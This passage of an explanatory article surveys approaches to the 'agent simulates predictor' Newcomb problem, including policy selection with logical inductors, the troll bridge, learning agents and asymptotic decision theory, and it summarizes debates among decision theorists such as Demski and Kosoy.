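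The effect depends on how much the agent trusts itself. Let d be the probability it gives to two-boxing while the axioms are inconsistent, and e the probability it gives to two-boxing by mistake while they are consistent. Given that it two-boxes, the probability that the box is full is d/(d + e), and its expected payoff in dollars is

1,000 + 1,000,000 × d/(d + e).

One-boxing can't pay more than $1,000,000, so two-boxing looks better whenever d/(d + e) is above 0.999, which means d is more than 999 times e. If d is one in a million, the agent takes both boxes unless it thinks it has at least about a one in a billion chance of two-boxing by mistake. When the axioms are consistent and Omega can follow this reasoning, Omega leaves the box empty, and the agent makes the mistake it thought so unlikely and gets $1,000.

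Mennen had no proof that his agent avoids this mistake, and he later decided the problem was more serious than he had first thought. The agent behaves well only if its trust in itself is limited, and that limit would be disastrous when it makes a series of choices and has to rely on its later ones. He wanted to replace the conditional expectation with a better account of what would happen if the agent acted differently, but he didn't know how to define one.

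Omega's behavior when its axioms are inconsistent therefore matters. Inconsistent axioms prove every statement, so an Omega that looks only for a proof of one-boxing will find one if it searches far enough, and will fill the box. This rule helps a FairBot-like agent, but the full box also gives Mennen's agent a reason to take both boxes. If Omega looks for proofs of both answers, its action depends on which proof it finds first.

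Mennen also considered a variant in which the agent has to report its simulation of Omega in its output, so it can't stop thinking once it has chosen a box. He suggested that the agent could divide its output into parts, fix its choice of boxes early, and produce the rest later. A simpler subroutine could run the full simulation, so that the agent could predict its own behavior more easily. This would need another rule for how to divide the output and allocate computing power to each part.

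### Choosing a policy before thinking further

Policy selection separates the early decision from the later thinking. It relies on a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as a slower process produces theorems.

A logical inductor works like a betting market. Programs trade shares in statements, and a share pays $1 if its statement turns out to be true. The inductor sets prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The prices serve as probabilities, and they can reflect a pattern long before anyone has proved it. If one program has predicted another correctly many times, for example, the market can assign a high probability to it doing so again.

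*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) describes an agent that consults the same inductor at two different times. Let n be the number of stages the agent can run the inductor for, and let f(n) be a much smaller number, such as log n.

1. The agent runs the inductor for f(n) stages.
2. For each policy on a list, it uses the current prices to estimate its payoff given that it adopts that policy. A policy is a program that takes the later market prices and returns an action.
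3. The agent adopts the policy with the highest estimate. Occasionally it picks a policy at random instead, so that it can learn how the others perform.
4. The agent runs the inductor up to stage n and does what its policy says to do at those prices.

#### How the agent gets the million

In Demski's version of ASP, Omega runs an inductor for g(n) stages, where f(n) < g(n) < n, and fills the box if the inductor is confident enough that the agent will one-box. More computing power can largely substitute for stronger axioms in this setting, because an inductor given enough time learns to trust the results of stronger proof systems. The agent therefore doesn't need a proof that Omega's axioms are sound.

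At stage f(n), the agent can't yet work out what Omega will do. But by the market's estimate, Omega will probably recognize a policy of one-boxing, so that policy has a higher estimated payoff than two-boxing. Omega can follow the computation that picks the policy, so it foresees one-boxing and fills the box. By stage n, the agent can work out that the box is full, but it still follows its policy and one-boxes.

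The best policy depends on how Omega's confidence that the agent will one-box determines the amount it puts in the box. If Omega fills the box whenever its confidence is at least 95%, the agent can one-box with a probability just above 95% and earn almost $50 more on average than by always one-boxing. If Omega instead puts in an amount proportional to its confidence, each extra percentage point in the probability of one-boxing adds $10,000 to the box and costs the agent only $10, so the agent should always one-box.

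Paul Christiano thought policy selection closely resembled Dai's UDT2, in which an agent also chooses a program to follow before it has finished thinking. Demski replied that policy selection has a precise definition, which UDT2 lacked. Policy selection also lets the agent use what it has learned by stage f(n), while UDT2 was meant to be fully updateless.

#### How early to choose

Policy selection doesn't specify how to choose f. If f(n) is too small, the market has barely started to learn, and the agent may pick a foolish policy. If f(n) is too large, the agent already knows the forecast when it picks its policy, and the ordinary ASP problem returns. An f that works against one Omega may be too large for an Omega with less computing power.

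The same trade-off arises in a version of Dai's coin problem that replaces the coin with the parity of a remote digit of π. In the original problem, agreeing to pay Omega $100 is the better policy before the toss. In the π version, the agent adopts the policy of paying as long as the market can't work out the digit by stage f(n). With a slower-growing f, the agent also adopts this policy for digits that are easier to compute, but it takes longer to arrive at reasonable policies.

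Demski called the method "just a dirty trick", although it solved more problems than any other trick he knew. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* ends with the question of whether there is a principled way to choose f. Years later, Richard Ngo suggested using an even earlier market, at stage f(f(n)), to decide how to use the one at stage f(n). Martín Soto replied that extra levels offer more protection from unwelcome information but give more control to a market with very little information. He thought the problem had no general solution, because an agent would need to know in advance which information to ignore. LessWrong posts were still linking to Demski's proposal in March 2026.

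#### The troll on the bridge

Changing f doesn't help with every problem. In one that Demski attributes mainly to a colleague named Sam, an agent can cross a bridge or stay put. It gets 5 for staying and normally gets 10 for crossing. But if the agent crosses because of one of its random experiments, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.

Let P be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets 0". Löb's theorem leads the agent to a false conclusion about what a deliberate crossing would pay:

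1. Suppose the market has a proof of P by stage f(n). The policy with the best estimate then doesn't cross.
2. If the agent crosses anyway, it must be experimenting.
3. The troll blows up the bridge, so the agent gets 0, and P is true.
4. The agent can carry out this argument, so it can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, it can prove P.

The agent then crosses the bridge only when it experiments, and those experiments confirm that crossing yields 0. However slowly f(n) grows, the early market will eventually find this proof.

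Demski had not checked the argument in detail. Christiano doubted it and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's initial money strongly favored crossing. Demski expected that trader to go bankrupt once the proof appeared, at least in an inductor that immediately gives proved statements a probability of 1. If Demski is right, policy selection can solve ASP and still leave the agent vulnerable to another kind of self-fulfilling proof.

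### Learning from repeated predictions

An agent that faces Omega many times may not need to prove anything about it, but ordinary trial and error can lead the agent to two-box. Suppose the agent nearly always takes one action and occasionally tries the other at random, and Omega isn't powerful enough to foresee these trials. Whatever is in the opaque box, two-boxing earns $1,000 more in that round. The agent gradually learns to two-box, Omega learns to expect it, and the agent ends up with $1,000 per round.

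In 2021, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied reinforcement learners that estimate the value of each action from past rewards. They proved that such an agent can't settle on a policy unless every action it takes is the best one given that policy. Always one-boxing doesn't meet this condition if Omega fills the box based on the agent's policy, because a rare act of two-boxing would then earn $1,001,000.

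#### Learning how the world depends on the agent

*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, a 2018 LessWrong post by Diffractor, proposes that the agent learn about whole strategies instead. The agent has a finite list of "embedders", each a hypothesis about how the payoff depends on the program that makes the choice. In the correct embedder for ASP, replacing the agent with "always one-box" changes both the action and Omega's forecast.

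On each round, the agent does three things:

1. It checks each embedder against reality. If the embedder, given the agent itself, predicts roughly the payoff that the agent actually gets, it passes.
2. Among the embedders that pass, the agent picks the one that promises the highest payoff for the best strategy.
3. It follows that strategy.

The correct embedder assigns $1,000,000 to "always one-box" and $1,000 to "always two-box". If the agent learns to use this embedder, it converges to one-boxing. A pessimistic embedder, which treats the box as always empty, also passes while the agent is two-boxing, but the highest payoff it assigns is only $1,000, so the agent prefers the correct embedder.

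The condition that the agent learns to use the correct embedder isn't met automatically. An optimistic embedder, in which the box is always full, also passes the check while the agent one-boxes and gets $1,000,000 each time, but it assigns a payoff of $1,001,000 to two-boxing. If the agent relies on this embedder and Omega starts to predict two-boxing, the payoff drops and the embedder fails the check. The agent may then return to one-boxing, which lets the optimistic embedder pass again. The post analyzes a similar instability in Chicken, where the agent can't reliably predict which of two embedders it will use.

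The theory also needs a finite list of embedders. For example, a button might give the agent an electric shock on every press. For each number n, the agent could have an embedder that predicts n shocks and then a reward on every later press. With infinitely many of these embedders, after every shock some embedder predicts that the rewards are about to start, so the agent keeps pressing.

#### The theorem that failed

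An earlier paper on asymptotic decision theory claimed that its method for choosing a strategy would do at least as well as every strategy on its list. The 2018 post gives counterexamples. In a simple one, two players win only if they make the same move, and the opponent uses the same probabilities as the agent. "Always left" and "always right" both win every time. But the original method splits its probability equally between strategies of equal value, so the players match only half the time.

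The post replaces the failed theorem with a conjecture that covers only embedders in which the agent would have no reason to wish it had been optimizing for some other world. The author tried once to prove the conjecture and twice to disprove it, failed each time, and suspected it was false. Nothing later in LessWrong's list of posts on ASP settles it.

The post did remove one objection to the theory. Researchers had set the theory aside because they thought it would make an agent crash into its own copy in the game of Chicken. The author found that this argument relied on confusing an agent that uses one embedder with an agent that uses three.

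Theorists have since extended AIXI, the model of an ideal learner, to agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. These agents can treat their own choice as evidence about other agents that run similar programs, which allows some new forms of cooperation. In ASP, this evidence is useful only until the agent has calculated the predictor's forecast.

#### Whether an impatient agent should two-box

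Demski and Vanessa Kosoy, who studies the theory of learning agents, disagreed about repeated versions of ASP in the comments under *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden, 2019). Kosoy argued that an agent that cares about the future will learn to one-box, because one-boxing now leads Omega to fill the box later. If the agent discounts the future steeply enough, it should two-box.

Suppose a simple Omega fills the box whenever the agent one-boxed in the previous round. One-boxing then costs the agent $1,000 now and earns it $1,000,000 in the next round. If the agent values a dollar in the next round at γ dollars today, it should one-box whenever γ is greater than 1/1000, so it should two-box only if it discounts the next round very steeply.

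Demski agreed with Kosoy about an Omega that learns only from earlier rounds, but he thought ASP raised a different problem. He asked Kosoy to imagine that Omega has read the agent's source code and has had time to think before the first round. The agent still has far more computing power, but Omega is likely to predict its first choice correctly. A predictable one-boxer would then earn more in the first round, so impatience wouldn't justify two-boxing. A patient agent might also be facing its last problem of this kind, with no future rewards to encourage it to one-box. If Omega can predict that the agent will therefore two-box, the agent loses the million, and the same reasoning may extend back to earlier rounds.

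Kosoy doubted that Omega could reliably predict the first choice of an agent with much more computing power than Omega, since the agent could work out the forecast and do the opposite. Demski answered that the agent could do this but had no particular reason to, so Omega had no reason to expect it. Kosoy also asked how the agent would know that Omega's first forecast was reliable. The agent would have to learn this somehow, perhaps by meeting many predictors in turn, and then it would also learn that one-boxing leads to full boxes.

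Demski proposed letting the agent spend the first part of its thinking time practicing on smaller problems of the same kind, trying to get the best payoff in each one separately. It might then notice that deciding early helps when someone is trying to predict its choice, and apply that lesson to the real problem. If it learned this too late, two-boxing would probably be its best remaining choice.

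Kosoy thought this was fairly reasonable and sketched how it could work for a learner with access to a separate computer. At the start of each round, Omega sees the agent's internal state and tries to simulate it. The simulation succeeds unless the agent asks the computer to run a program that requires too much computation for Omega to follow. If the simulation fails, Omega may assume that the agent will two-box.

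The agent can then learn that if it runs no expensive programs and one-boxes, Omega will fill the box. This rule doesn't describe Omega completely, but following it guarantees $1,000,000 per round. The agent might also learn exactly how Omega's forecast depends on the agent's internal state. That knowledge doesn't guarantee a better payoff, because the agent can't infer from it what its own state will be. If Omega offers no way to earn more, the agent converges to one-boxing without running the expensive programs.

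This is much like the 2012 agent that kept track of its own running time, except that Kosoy's agent learns the benefit of being predictable from experience. It needs enough rounds to learn from, and it must allow from the start that running a program can have effects beyond the answer it returns. Kosoy thought a realistic agent should allow for such effects anyway, though doing so has a drawback. Her sketch doesn't cover the single encounter that worried Demski, unless the agent has already learned the rule from similar problems.
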